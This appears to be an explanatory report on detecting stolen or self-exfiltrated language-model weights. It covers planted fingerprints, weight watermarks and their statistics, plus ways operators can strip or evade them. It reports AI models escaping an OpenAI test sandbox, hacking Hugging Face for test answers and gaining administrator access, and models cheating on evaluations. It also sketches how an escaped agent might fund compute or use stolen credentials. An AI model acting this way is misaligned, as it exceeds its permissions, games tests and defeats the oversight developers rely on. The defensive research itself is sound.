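# Identifying stolen or escaped model weights running outside their developer

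## What it takes to recognise a model outside its developer

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers only exchange text with the model. If someone else gets the file, a second model with the same abilities can run on machines the developer doesn't know about. Identifying stolen or escaped weights means finding that second model and then showing that its weights came from the developer's. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for the second step, treats that step as a decision from limited evidence, which can mistake an unrelated model for a copy or fail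 to recognise a real one.

Running a model takes the weights, code that lays out how the numbers connect, and enough processors to hold them in memory. None of this requires contact with the developer. People already do it lawfully with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users run such models on their own hardware, that outsiders have trouble finding out what they do with them, and that anyone can strip out the safety constraints. The same would be true of a stolen closed model, except that its developer never agreed to release it. The developer could no longer ban an abusive account or switch the model off. Recovering the weights would not undo the loss either, because whoever took them can make any number of backups.

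### How a copy gets out, and how it then runs

Security people worry most about theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises Financial Times reporting on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, which put both companies at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from RAND, a US research organisation. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings come from two unnamed people, so they are indicative at best. Insiders are also a threat. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of an employee using a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

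A state that stole a model's weights would probably run the model privately, for its own analysts or hackers, without a public endpoint (a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's answers). A criminal group has more reason to sell the weights, or to sell access to an endpoint that runs the model under another name.

Partners that hold the weights, such as cloud hosts and some early customers, can also leak them. The best-known leak, of the model miqu-1-70b in 2024, appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Once a file is public, many people can run it at once, some after modifying it and some as a paid service, but the developer can at least download it too.

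Finally, an agent could copy itself out. Agents are models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line, carrying out many steps without a person in between. According to Transformer, control researchers at the leading companies work to prevent a scenario in which a model escapes its test environment and copies its weights to an outside server. Such a copy would need processors and would most likely have to earn or steal the money for them online, so the developer would be looking for something that opens accounts, writes messages and rents computers. This is a forecast that is not based on any confirmed case.

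### What the developer can examine

A suspect is whatever is being tested for descent from the developer's model, which could be a model file, an endpoint, or just a body of text. Everything that follows depends on how much of the suspect the developer can access.

With text access, the developer sees only the model's text output. If the developer can send prompts, it can try a secret prompt or collect thousands of answers and look for statistical patterns. In the most limited case, it has only some emails that an agent may have written.

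Probability access means that the endpoint also returns the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) it might have produced. Two unrelated models may both complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", but one may give the word a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.88, and their next most likely words may differ too. Over a few hundred prompts, such differences add up to a good deal of evidence that the models are different.

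Weight access means having the suspect model's weight file. The developer can compare it with its own, number by number, and can also run the model in-house to get its text and probabilities with no operator filtering them. Liu and colleagues use the common research terms: black-box for query access only, grey-box for limited internal information (token probabilities would be one kind) and white-box for access to the weights.

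How the weights left the developer largely determines what level of access outsiders have. If the weights leak to a public site, outsiders can inspect them immediately. If the model runs behind a commercial endpoint, they can see its text output and sometimes its output probabilities. If an intelligence agency holds the copy, outsiders may be unable to query it at all, in which case no test works.

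### Traces, changes and errors

The developer looks for one of three kinds of trace. A natural fingerprint is a distinguishing trait that a model has from ordinary training. For example, a model might pick 47 far more often than other models do when users ask for a random number. A planted fingerprint is a secret prompt and answer that the developer trained into the model, such as a nonsense phrase about violet ledgers to which only this model replies "harbour moth". A weight watermark is a keyed statistical pattern stored in the weights, which the developer detects in the model's text or in the weights directly. The developer might, for example, adjust the weights so that the model slightly favours words from a list that only the holder of a secret key can reconstruct.

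Papers use these names inconsistently. Liu and colleagues count everything a developer deliberately adds as a watermark, and they point out that one paper calls the secret-prompt technique "instructional fingerprinting" while another calls it "backdoor watermarking". The differences between the methods matter more than their names. A developer can look for a natural fingerprint after the loss without any preparation, but the conclusion rests on similarity and is generally probabilistic. A planted fingerprint or a watermark gives more deliberate evidence, but the developer has to add it before the weights leave.

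A copy rarely stays as it was. Some of the changes are routine engineering with no intent to hide anything:

- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.
- Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights, as when a company trains a copy on its own customer-service transcripts.
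- Merging combines the weights of several related models into one. In the simplest version, a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3.

Distillation is different because it produces a new model. Someone trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs without having the teacher's weights, for instance by collecting a million of the teacher's answers to programming questions and training a smaller model to reproduce them.

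Two statistics indicate how far to trust a match. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that a test wrongly flags as copies. If a developer tries its test on 500 models it knows to be unrelated and the test flags five, the rate is 1%. The p-value applies to a single result and is the probability of a result at least that strong if the suspect were unrelated to the developer's model. Suppose an unrelated model would give the planted answer to any one secret prompt one time in ten, and the suspect gives it to three prompts out of three. If the prompts are independent, the p-value is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

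A p-value of 0.001 means that an unrelated model would match this strongly about one time in a thousand, not that the suspect has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unrelated. A developer that tests 20,000 unrelated endpoints and flags every result at 0.001 or below should expect about 20 false alarms.

### Four things that look alike

The p-value is also limited because it compares the result with only one alternative, that the suspect is unrelated to the developer's model. A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence that the suspect was not trained independently. It is much less useful for distinguishing a copy from a relay or a distilled student, the other two possible sources of familiar answers.

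| Suspect | Weights behind the answers | Resemblance in text | Resemblance in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The developer's, perhaps modified, on someone else's machines | Close, less so after heavy changes | Yes, though changes can blur it |
| Relay | The developer's, on the developer's own service | As good as exact | The relay has no weights to compare |
| Distilled student | Its own, from training on the developer's answers | Partial | None expected |
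| Independently trained model | Its own | Whatever chance and shared training data produce | None expected |

A relay passes prompts on to the developer's official service and holds no weights itself. Its answers will pass nearly every test because they come from the developer's model. A developer that tested only the text could therefore announce a theft when it had found only a reseller. To tell a relay from a stolen copy, the developer can send the suspect service a distinctive test prompt and check whether it appears in the official service's logs.

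A distilled student, meaning a model trained on another model's outputs, is a harder case because it can pick up the teacher's phrasing and some of its quirks. Such students are not rare, as several developers now complain of large distillation campaigns. The student's maker may have broken the terms of service, but nobody has taken any weights, and shutting down the student would do nothing about a copy running somewhere else. Investigators can usually tell a student from a copy if they have access to the suspect model's weights, but they may not be able to if they only have its text.

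Independently trained models resemble each other because they learn from much of the same text. A model may even give a rival's name as its own if its training data included enough of the rival's conversations. Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, because training on a similar one can confound the test. The "none expected" in the table also has an exception, since two companies that each fine-tune the same open-weight model end up with closely matching weights even though neither copied the other. The developer therefore needs to show a match with the part of the model that it alone produced.

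### What is publicly known about weights leaving a lab

As of late 2026, no frontier model developer has publicly confirmed that someone stole a model's weights or that a model copied out its own. In one near miss, in May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and through it reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), the attackers took limited credential material from code repositories, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property or production systems.

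The July 2026 incident is the one people most often describe as an escape. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models, during an internal test of hacking ability, had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The agents obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, and some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Smaller breaches of test rules are common. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, the UK's AI Security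 Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

None of this amounts to weights leaving, because developers usually keep the weights on inference servers, which compute the model's answers, and run the agent's commands on a separate computer, the sandbox. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox controls the machine where its commands run. To take the weights, it would still have to get into the inference servers and move an enormous file past whatever limits the company sets on outgoing traffic.

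In July the agents got beyond the sandbox and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, though by OpenAI's description this cluster supported the virtual machines, which puts it on the side where commands execute. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights and promised tighter control over access to weights in general. These steps secure the original weights but don't show whether a copy exists, and OpenAI did not state in its July disclosure or later updates whether any weights left.

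Outsiders checked only part of the incident. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but the request covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's timeline dates the administrator access to July 19, after that period. The security firm CrowdStrike did help OpenAI validate its understanding of what the models had done inside its network. Probably no weights left, but that conclusion relies on the usual separation of machines and on OpenAI's own investigation, and nobody has published a demonstration of it.

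The absence of a confirmed case may offer limited reassurance, because incidents can go undetected or undisclosed. The agents had regained internet access by July 8, but the alert that led OpenAI to them came on July 19. In a separate incident, an unreleased OpenAI model posted benchmark results to the code-sharing site GitHub against instructions, and Transformer puts the delay before public disclosure at ten weeks or more. Transformer also quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face break-in would seemingly not have been reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. A state that had stolen a model would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

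An agent can also run outside the developer's systems while the model's weights stay inside. The program that drives an agent's loop is small, and a copy on an outside computer could use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the developer's servers. To anyone dealing with it, the agent would look like an escaped model. The developer would find its calls in the access logs and could stop them by revoking the credentials.

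## Planting secret prompts and answers before a loss

A developer that has planted fingerprints in its model can test a suspect model with only text access, by sending its secret prompts and counting how many of the expected answers come back. It can't add fingerprints after a loss, so it has to mark every version worth stealing beforehand, including internal ones like the research model in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

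### The procedure, and an early version of it

The developer chooses prompts that ordinary users will almost never send, and answers that an unmarked model is unlikely to give. It fine-tunes the model on these pairs, checks that the model still does its normal work as well as before, and stores the pairs somewhere safe. If the developer later finds a suspect model, it sends that model the prompts.

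Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted secret prompts and answers in 11 open-weight models of up to 13 billion weights. Each of their ten prompts was a scramble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog. They trained the models on these ten pairs together with 50 ordinary instructions, which kept the models from producing nonsense. Training a 13-billion-weight model took under a minute on one processor. To imitate a thief, they then fine-tuned the marked models on 15,000 to 73,000 ordinary examples and tried the secret prompts again.

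With the first text-only version, ten of the 11 models recalled only 32% to 44% of the pairs after fine-tuning, and perfect recall needed a variant that works only with access to the suspect's weights. Wrapping the scrambled text in a normal-looking dialogue and training the model on the answer alone improved recall, and the fine-tuned model still recalled every pair in 11 of 12 further tests. But one fine-tuned model also gave the hedgehog answer to 36% of prompts that merely resembled the real ones. The pairs also could not prove that the developer had chosen them before the dispute, and Xu and colleagues concluded that preventing false claims would take a trusted third party.

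The list of prompt-and-answer pairs should be stored on a different system from the weights, with different access rights, because anyone who takes both knows which behaviour to remove. The list should also include the date and the version of the model that carries each pair.

### Chain & Hash: letting a hash pick the answers

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen number. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a hash to take the choice of answers out of the developer's hands:

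1. The developer writes ten prompts. They can be strings of ten random tokens, or sensible questions on subjects so odd that hardly anyone would ask them.
2. It draws up a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt", and numbers them from 0 to 255.
3. For each prompt, it joins that prompt to the full set of ten prompts and the full list of answers, and hashes the result.
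4. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the answer. If the byte is 47, the model has to learn answer 47 for that prompt.

Each hash is computed from all ten prompts and the whole list, so changing any word in them reassigns all ten answers. If a company noticed that a rival's model happens to reply "Absolutely" to some odd question and claimed this as a planted pair, a judge would recompute the hash and almost certainly get a different answer. A developer with an honest claim hands over the prompts, the list and the hash function, so anyone can work out the ten answers and try the prompts on the suspect model. Russinovich and colleagues count two correct answers out of ten as a match.

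System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator puts in front of every user's message, can seriously weaken planted pairs. When Russinovich and colleagues planted the older hedgehog-style pairs in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a system prompt asking for courteous answers cut the probability of the expected answer to below 0.04. They therefore train the model on each secret prompt under many different system prompts, always with the same answer and with a few random tokens around the prompt. They also train it on ordinary questions paired with its original answers, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

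The tests covered four models of up to 13 billion weights. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, changed by less than 1%. School mathematics scores fell more in some cases, including by 6% for one model. Under seven system prompts, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate and one that restricted it to the weather, the random-token prompts stayed above 99% of full strength, while the natural questions averaged 83%. Without the varied training, some of the same system prompts erased the signal.

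Results after fine-tuning were more mixed. Russinovich and colleagues measure how many trials it takes to have a 99% chance of getting two different correct answers, where one trial is apparently one pass through the whole set. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed at most two passes with natural questions, but up to 25 with random tokens. The base version of the model, after general instruction training, needed at most two passes with random tokens, but up to 270 with natural questions when the system prompt said every reply had to begin with "ANSWER:". (In the base model tests, the developer could also adapt the format of its prompts.) A cautious developer would plant both kinds. Storing the weights at 8 bits reduced the signal by less than 2.5%, though deliberate countermeasures reduced it far more.

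### How often an unrelated model matches by chance

Suppose the developer asks ten prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1/256 chance of giving each named answer, as it would if it picked blindly from the list. The chance of no matches is (255/256)^10, or 96.16%. The chance of exactly one is 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)^9, or 3.77%. Two or more matches happen about 7 times in 10,000, and three or more about 7 times in a million.

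The result depends heavily on the chance for a single prompt:

| Matches out of ten | Chance per prompt 1/1,000 | Chance per prompt 1/256 | Chance per prompt 1/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 3 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 17 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 143,000 | 1 in 160 |
| At least 4 | 1 in 4.8 billion | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 2,300 |

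A real model can reply with anything, not only with entries on the list, so 1/256 is usually too high. Russinovich and colleagues measured a rate below 1/1,000 on models without the fingerprint, from which they calculate a false-positive rate of 4.48 in 100,000. Using 1/256 is still safer for planning. At that rate, a developer that tested 20,000 unrelated endpoints would expect about 13 false alarms at a threshold of two matches, and probably none at three.

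These calculations assume that the matches are independent, meaning that a match on one prompt makes a match on another no more likely. The hash helps because it assigns answers as if at random, so before the assignment even a model that says "Sure" to everything has an independent 1/256 chance of matching on each prompt. But the developer then uses one fixed set of answers, and about one set in six assigns the same answer to at least two of its ten prompts. If that answer is "Sure", and 5% of unrelated models open every reply with "Sure", then at least 5% of unrelated models will show two matches, which is about 75 times the calculated rate. A scheme that uses one answer for all ten prompts is more exposed to this problem, and depends entirely on that answer being rare.

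Before any loss, the developer can check how often the planted answers appear by chance by running the real prompts on unrelated open-weight models, using its own machines to keep the prompts secret. Running ten prompts on 500 models gives 5,000 answers, so a 1/256 chance of a match predicts about 20 matches. Sixty matches would mean that the assumed chance is too low. Twenty matches bunched in five or six models would mean that the prompts are not independent. In either case, the developer should replace the prompt-answer pairs responsible. If none of the 500 models matches on two prompts, that shows only that the rate of such double matches is probably below 0.6%. Fifty fine-tuned versions of one Llama model also provide little more evidence than one model.

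Repeated passes also raise the chance of false matches if the suspect model varies its answers at random and the developer counts every prompt that matches at least once. The rate of 4.48 in 100,000 applies to asking each prompt once. At 1/1,000 per attempt, the chance that an unrelated model produces at least two false matches rises to 2.4% after 25 passes and about 72% after 270. The fine-tuned model that needed 270 passes had therefore effectively lost its fingerprint. The developer should fix the number of passes in advance and set the match threshold to suit that number.

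The table also shows a gap in the protection against invented matches. Russinovich and colleagues calculate the odds of forging all ten answers as 1 in 256^10, but their threshold requires only two matches. A dishonest claimant could take ten prompts, record how a rival's model answers them, put those answers on its list, and reshuffle the list until the hash happens to agree with the rival's model on two prompts. That would take about 1,500 attempts, which a laptop can make in well under a second. The remedy is to fix the prompts and the list before the suspect model exists, for example by depositing a dated hash of both with an outsider. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling disputes by whose fingerprint appears in the earliest public version of the model, but this doesn't work for a closed model, which has no public version.

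### Thousands of pairs, and a different set for each copy

Every test reveals its prompts to whoever runs the suspect model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) assumes that, in the worst case, a prompt-answer pair becomes public, and so useless, after a single use. A developer that expects to test many suspects therefore needs a large stock of pairs.

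Training a model to follow ordinary English sentences with random words conflicts with what the model has learned, and its scores fall noticeably after about 256 such pairs. Nonsense prompts do less damage, but an operator can spot them easily. Nasery and colleagues use a method they call Perinucleus sampling to choose answers that are plausible but uncommon, so the model has to change only slightly to learn them. The developer ranks the model's possible next words after the prompt, skips the most likely ones, which together cover 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. After "The baker opened early and sold fresh", the most likely words might be "bread", "pastries" and "loaves", and the planted answer would be one of "rolls", "pies" or "cakes".

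To protect the model during training, the developer moves the weights three-quarters of the way back towards their original values after each step, and mixes ordinary text generated by the model into the training data. Using both safeguards, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 prompt-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its average score on six standard tests.

With 1,024 pairs, the safeguards raised the model's score but made the pairs less durable. With them, the model scored 61.1 and kept 77% of the pairs after fine-tuning on general instructions, compared with 58.0 and 97% without them. Ordinary prompts with random answers led to a score of only 55.8 under the same safeguards, and 9% of those pairs survived. The share that survives also falls as the number of pairs grows. Of 8,192 pairs, a little over 60% survived, or about 5,000.

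Standard tests may miss some of the harm the method does to a model. When Russinovich and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it worked perfectly under the default system prompt, but recall fell below 10% under prompts that changed the style of the replies. Adapting the training to chat brought recall back to about 90%, but the model then stopped following system prompts reliably in normal use, which paying customers would notice.

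Each pair is also weaker evidence. A model with no link to the developer may well favour one of the same three words, so it is safest to assume that such a model has up to a 1/3 chance of matching on each prompt. If the developer asks M prompts and gets m matches, Nasery and colleagues show that the false-positive rate is at most exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²), provided that m exceeds M/3. Two matches out of ten are therefore no evidence of a link, but 60 out of 100 lower the bound to about 7 in 10 million. The developer can make up for weak pairs by using many of them.

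A large stock of pairs also lets the developer mark each copy differently, which is useful when cloud hosts and early customers hold the weights, as in the 2024 leak of miqu-1-70b. The developer assigns pairs to each copy independently and at random. With 2,048 pairs and a 24.3% chance of including each one, a copy holds about 498 pairs and shares about 121 of them with any other copy. When a suspect model appears, the developer gives it all 2,048 prompts and scores each copy by how many of that copy's pairs the suspect answers correctly. The leaked copy should score about 498 and the others about 121. Fine-tuning would lower both scores but leave a gap between them.

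Nasery and colleagues tested this with 2,048 marked copies. Once the stock exceeded about 2,048 pairs, the scores almost always identified a leaked copy, even when three recipients had pooled theirs to hide the source. The number of pairs needed grows slowly with the number of copies but steeply with the number of recipients who collude. Chain & Hash also has a version for separate copies, in which any two copies share at least two pairs. It needs at least N(N − 1) pairs for N copies, which is a manageable 380 for 20 partners but more than four million for 2,048. Either scheme identifies the copy that leaked, but doesn't establish whether the partner leaked it or someone stole it from the partner.

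A separate training run for every copy becomes expensive with hundreds of recipients. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network once. That network then turns a written description of a secret prompt and answer into a small adjustment to the model's weights, with no further training. The paper counts a mark as working if the model's reply moves significantly closer to the target text, a lenient test that about one description in 20 would pass even if the adjustment did nothing. Across 15 models of up to 7 billion weights, at least 96% of 300 new descriptions produced a working mark, and at least 94% still worked with the weights stored at 8 bits. Changes in average scores on three tests ranged from a 2.5-point drop to a 6.4-point gain.

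### When the operator can alter the answers

Someone who runs a stolen model controls everything between the weights and the user, so they can change a reply before sending it. A court case may also force the developer to reveal a secret prompt and its answer, and the operator can then train that response out of this copy and others. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) design for this situation by keeping part of the fingerprint outside the model.

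A registration authority generates a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to create an encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into a coded string. The developer trains the model to turn these strings back into the original sentences, with redundancy added by an error-correcting code. To test a suspect model, a judge encodes a sentence, sends the string, uses the redundancy to repair what errors it can in the reply, and measures how closely the result resembles the sentence. Each test uses a different sentence. Revealing one pair gives away little, because the model has learned a general relation between strings and sentences, and the encoder that defines this relation is not in the stolen file.

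Xiong and colleagues report that the test succeeded every time on 12 models of up to 13 billion weights, even after edits to the replies and attempts to train out a revealed pair. The hedgehog-style fingerprints failed under the same treatment. A key with a single error triggered nothing. The method requires a trusted authority and judge, and it weakens the model somewhat. A 7-billion-weight Mistral model fell from 64% to 55% on a language-understanding test, though a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 lost only one point. The security proof assumes a simple linear encoder and an opponent who has seen only a limited number of pairs. No planted fingerprint can provide evidence if the service declines to answer.

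The judge in iSeal accepts a reply that is close enough, whereas Chain & Hash accepts only replies that begin with exactly the right words. Exact matching is simple to explain, and the developer can calculate its chance rate in advance, but one added word at the front, such as "ANSWER:", turns a true match into a miss. Lenient matching recovers those cases but produces more accidental matches. Suppose that accepting the expected answer, such as "Sure", anywhere in the first sentence raises the chance of an accidental match per prompt from 1/256 to 1/25. One unrelated model in 17 would then match on at least two of ten prompts, and the developer would have to require four matches to get back to roughly the original protection.

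Longer answers ease the trade-off. An unrelated model may well answer "Sure" by chance, but it is very unlikely to reproduce most of a particular news sentence from a coded string, so a judge can accept a few altered words. The developer still needs to test how many alterations to allow. Xiong and colleagues set their threshold by comparing 100 samples from a marked model with 100 from its unmarked original, but even zero false matches in 100 samples can't rule out a false-positive rate of 3% per prompt. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) allows more variation by spreading the developer's signature across the meaning of many natural-looking answers, so no single answer has to be exact. For any such scheme, the developer needs scores from a wide range of unrelated models before it can calculate a p-value for a match.

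## Planting a watermark in the weights

Most text watermarks do not help find a stolen model because they are not in its weights. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and separate serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A watermark added during sampling is part of that software. It may raise the scores of certain tokens or, in a family of methods that Liu and colleagues call keyed sampling, replace the random numbers used for each pick with numbers computed from a secret key. Someone who steals only the weights will run them with other software, so the output will not carry the watermark.

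To make a watermark stay with the weights when they are copied, the developer has to change the weights themselves, so that the model's token scores already favor the watermark's pattern before any sampling software processes them. A watermark added during sampling can still help identify a relay. If a suspect endpoint's answers carry the watermark of the developer's official service, the endpoint is probably forwarding queries to that service, although a model trained on watermarked text can also pick up the watermark.

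### Green tokens and the z-score

The usual starting point is the red-green watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share, γ, of the vocabulary, and the software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. The split changes with the preceding token, so "river" may be green after "the" and red after "a", and the watermark doesn't favour any word everywhere. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

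Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the draw by e^δ, which is about 55 when δ = 4. Green tokens that together had a 25% chance of coming next then have about a 95% chance.

In text without the watermark, a share of about γ of the tokens will be green by luck. The detector measures how far the count goes beyond that:

z = (N_G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

Here L is the number of tokens counted, N_G is the number that are green, and γL is the number expected to be green by chance. The square root is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, so z is the excess measured in standard deviations.

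Suppose γ is 0.25 and 27% of a suspect's tokens are green. A sample of 4,000 tokens then has 1,080 green tokens, 80 more than the 1,000 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 27.4, so z is 80/27.4, or about 2.9. An unrelated model would score that high roughly one time in 600. In 40,000 tokens, the same 27% gives an excess of 800 and the standard deviation is 86.6, so z is about 9.2, a score an unrelated model would practically never reach. The excess grows in proportion to the amount of text, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so even a weak watermark becomes detectable if the developer can collect enough answers.

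### Training the mark into one secret domain

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained a red-green watermark into three chat models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The mark appears only in a domain that the developer keeps secret, and their main example is French. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the teacher:

1. On French text, the developer takes the frozen copy's token probabilities, applies the green boost to them, and trains the model to reproduce the boosted probabilities.
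2. On a mix of general instructions and web text, it trains the model to keep the frozen copy's ordinary probabilities, with a penalty for any token that becomes more likely than before.

After 2,500 training steps, the model favours green tokens in French whatever software runs it. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it 1,000 ordinary French prompts, such as a request to define "hypocrite", joins the answers (at most 200 tokens each) and computes a single z-score for the combined text. The test requires only text access, and the prompts look like normal traffic to the operator. Gloaguen and colleagues put the cost at about 20 US cents at GPT-5 prices.

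They used γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, and set the threshold at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1. They ran the test five times on each modified model, and it found the mark every time in all 30 situations they tried:

- The mark survived every sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common) and every system prompt, including one that ordered the model to reply only in English.
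- It survived quantization to 8 and 4 bits.
- It survived pruning, which sets the weights that seem least important to zero, even when half of the weights were gone.
- It survived fine-tuning on general instructions, on mathematics and on real French conversations, the last of which directly overwrites the marked behaviour.

Deliberate rewriting of the answers weakened the signal in each one, but a thousand answers still held more than enough of it.

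For comparison, Gloaguen and colleagues planted hedgehog-style and Perinucleus fingerprints in the same models. Both failed completely once half the weights were removed, and they passed reliably in only two of 36 fine-tuning tests. These results look much worse than the 77% of pairs that Nasery and colleagues saw survive, but the tests differ. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted both methods to chat models and accepted only exact matches with the trained replies.

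Marking only French also made the watermark more durable than marking all text. After fine-tuning on material outside the secret domain, a version of Qwen2.5-3B with a watermark on all text lost much more of its signal in French than a version with a French-only watermark. A likely reason is that ordinary English training text has no green bias, so training on it weakens the bias in a fully marked model. A model marked only in French already writes unbiased English, so the same training changes it less.

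The domain has to leave the model some choice of words. In mathematics there is often only one sensible next token, so the watermark can rarely change which token the model picks, and the developer needs more answers to detect it. The developer also needs the domain to stay secret, because an operator who learned it could refuse prompts in that domain, although this would turn away real users.

### Pooling the answers, and counting each phrase once

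Text watermarks normally have to be detectable in a single piece of writing, such as an essay or email. With γ = 0.25, a 200-token answer needs about 37% green tokens to reach a z-score of 4. A developer testing an endpoint can combine a thousand such answers into 200,000 tokens, of which only 25.4% need to be green. A watermark too faint to detect in any one answer can therefore still identify the model.

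The formula treats each token as an independent draw, but tokens in repeated phrases are not independent. Suppose an unrelated model opens each of 800 answers with "Bien sûr", and each answer is 50 tokens long. The key alone determines whether "sûr" is green after "Bien", and there is a one-in-four chance that it is. If so, those openings contribute 800 green tokens instead of the expected 200. The 600 extra green tokens in a pool of 40,000 give a z-score of 6.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a watermark but results from a single one-in-four chance.

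The developer therefore keeps only the first occurrence of each pair of neighbouring tokens in the pooled answers, so common phrases count once however often they appear. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that, after this step and a small correction to the standard deviation, the z-score of an unmarked model approaches a standard normal distribution if the text is varied enough.

The watermark has an advantage over planted fingerprints because the developer can calculate its false-positive rate without first measuring how unrelated models behave. The chance that a token is green comes from the developer's own random key, so it is the same for every model that has never been exposed to the mark.

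As with planted pairs, the developer should deposit a dated hash of the key beforehand, to show that it didn't try keys until one matched a rival's answers. About one key in 32,000 would give those answers a z-score above 4 by luck, though no search through keys could produce a z-score of 10.

### What the French mark did to the French

The watermark seriously harmed the model's French, and the original tests understated the harm. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, rebuilt the watermarked version of Llama-3.1-8B and gave it 500 story prompts translated into French. Its accuracy on a French benchmark had fallen only from 0.64 to 0.61, but the perplexity of its stories rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and an AI judge's score for them, based mainly on grammar and fluency, fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10.

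Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another model to predict. A value of 4.63 means each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among four or five equally likely options, and a value of 28.27 corresponds to about 28 options.

The benchmark missed most of the damage because it measures accuracy on tasks that require little writing, such as multiple-choice questions. Gloaguen and colleagues had also reported a figure labelled perplexity, which rose only slightly, but Hwang and colleagues found that the code behind it computed mean token entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the scoring model's predictions for the next token are, regardless of how improbable the actual next token was. A warning sign did appear in the appendix to the original paper, where an AI judge's scores for the same model's French answers fell from 6.90 to 4.82, while its scores for general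 questions hardly moved.

A boost of 4 can spoil a sentence. For example, after "La capitale de l'Australie est", the teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 97% and spread the other 3% over hundreds of bad alternatives. If "Canberra" is red and a quarter of the remaining 3% is green, the boost raises those green alternatives from 0.75% to about 29%. The teacher is then wrong or incoherent almost three times in ten, and the model trained to imitate it learns to do the same.

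Weakening the boost only partly solves the problem. With δ = 2, the perplexity was still more than twice that of the unmarked model. With δ = 1, the mark was no longer reliably detectable after the worst of the deployment changes.

### Boosting only near ties

Hwang and colleagues keep the large boost but apply it to far fewer tokens. A green token gets the boost only if its score is within a threshold τ (tau) of the top score. A difference of 1 between two scores means that one token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. In the Australian example, an alternative with a probability of 1% scores 4.6 below "Canberra", so with a threshold of 1 it gets no boost. If "Canberra" is green, the boost makes it even more likely. After "Le film était", where "long" might have a probability of 20% and "beau" 18%, the scores differ by only 0.1, so a green "beau" can overtake "long" without harming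 the sentence.

In the version described here, τ is the median difference between the two top scores, measured at every position in the French training text. The resulting marks are sparse, which a developer can tolerate because it pools the answers.

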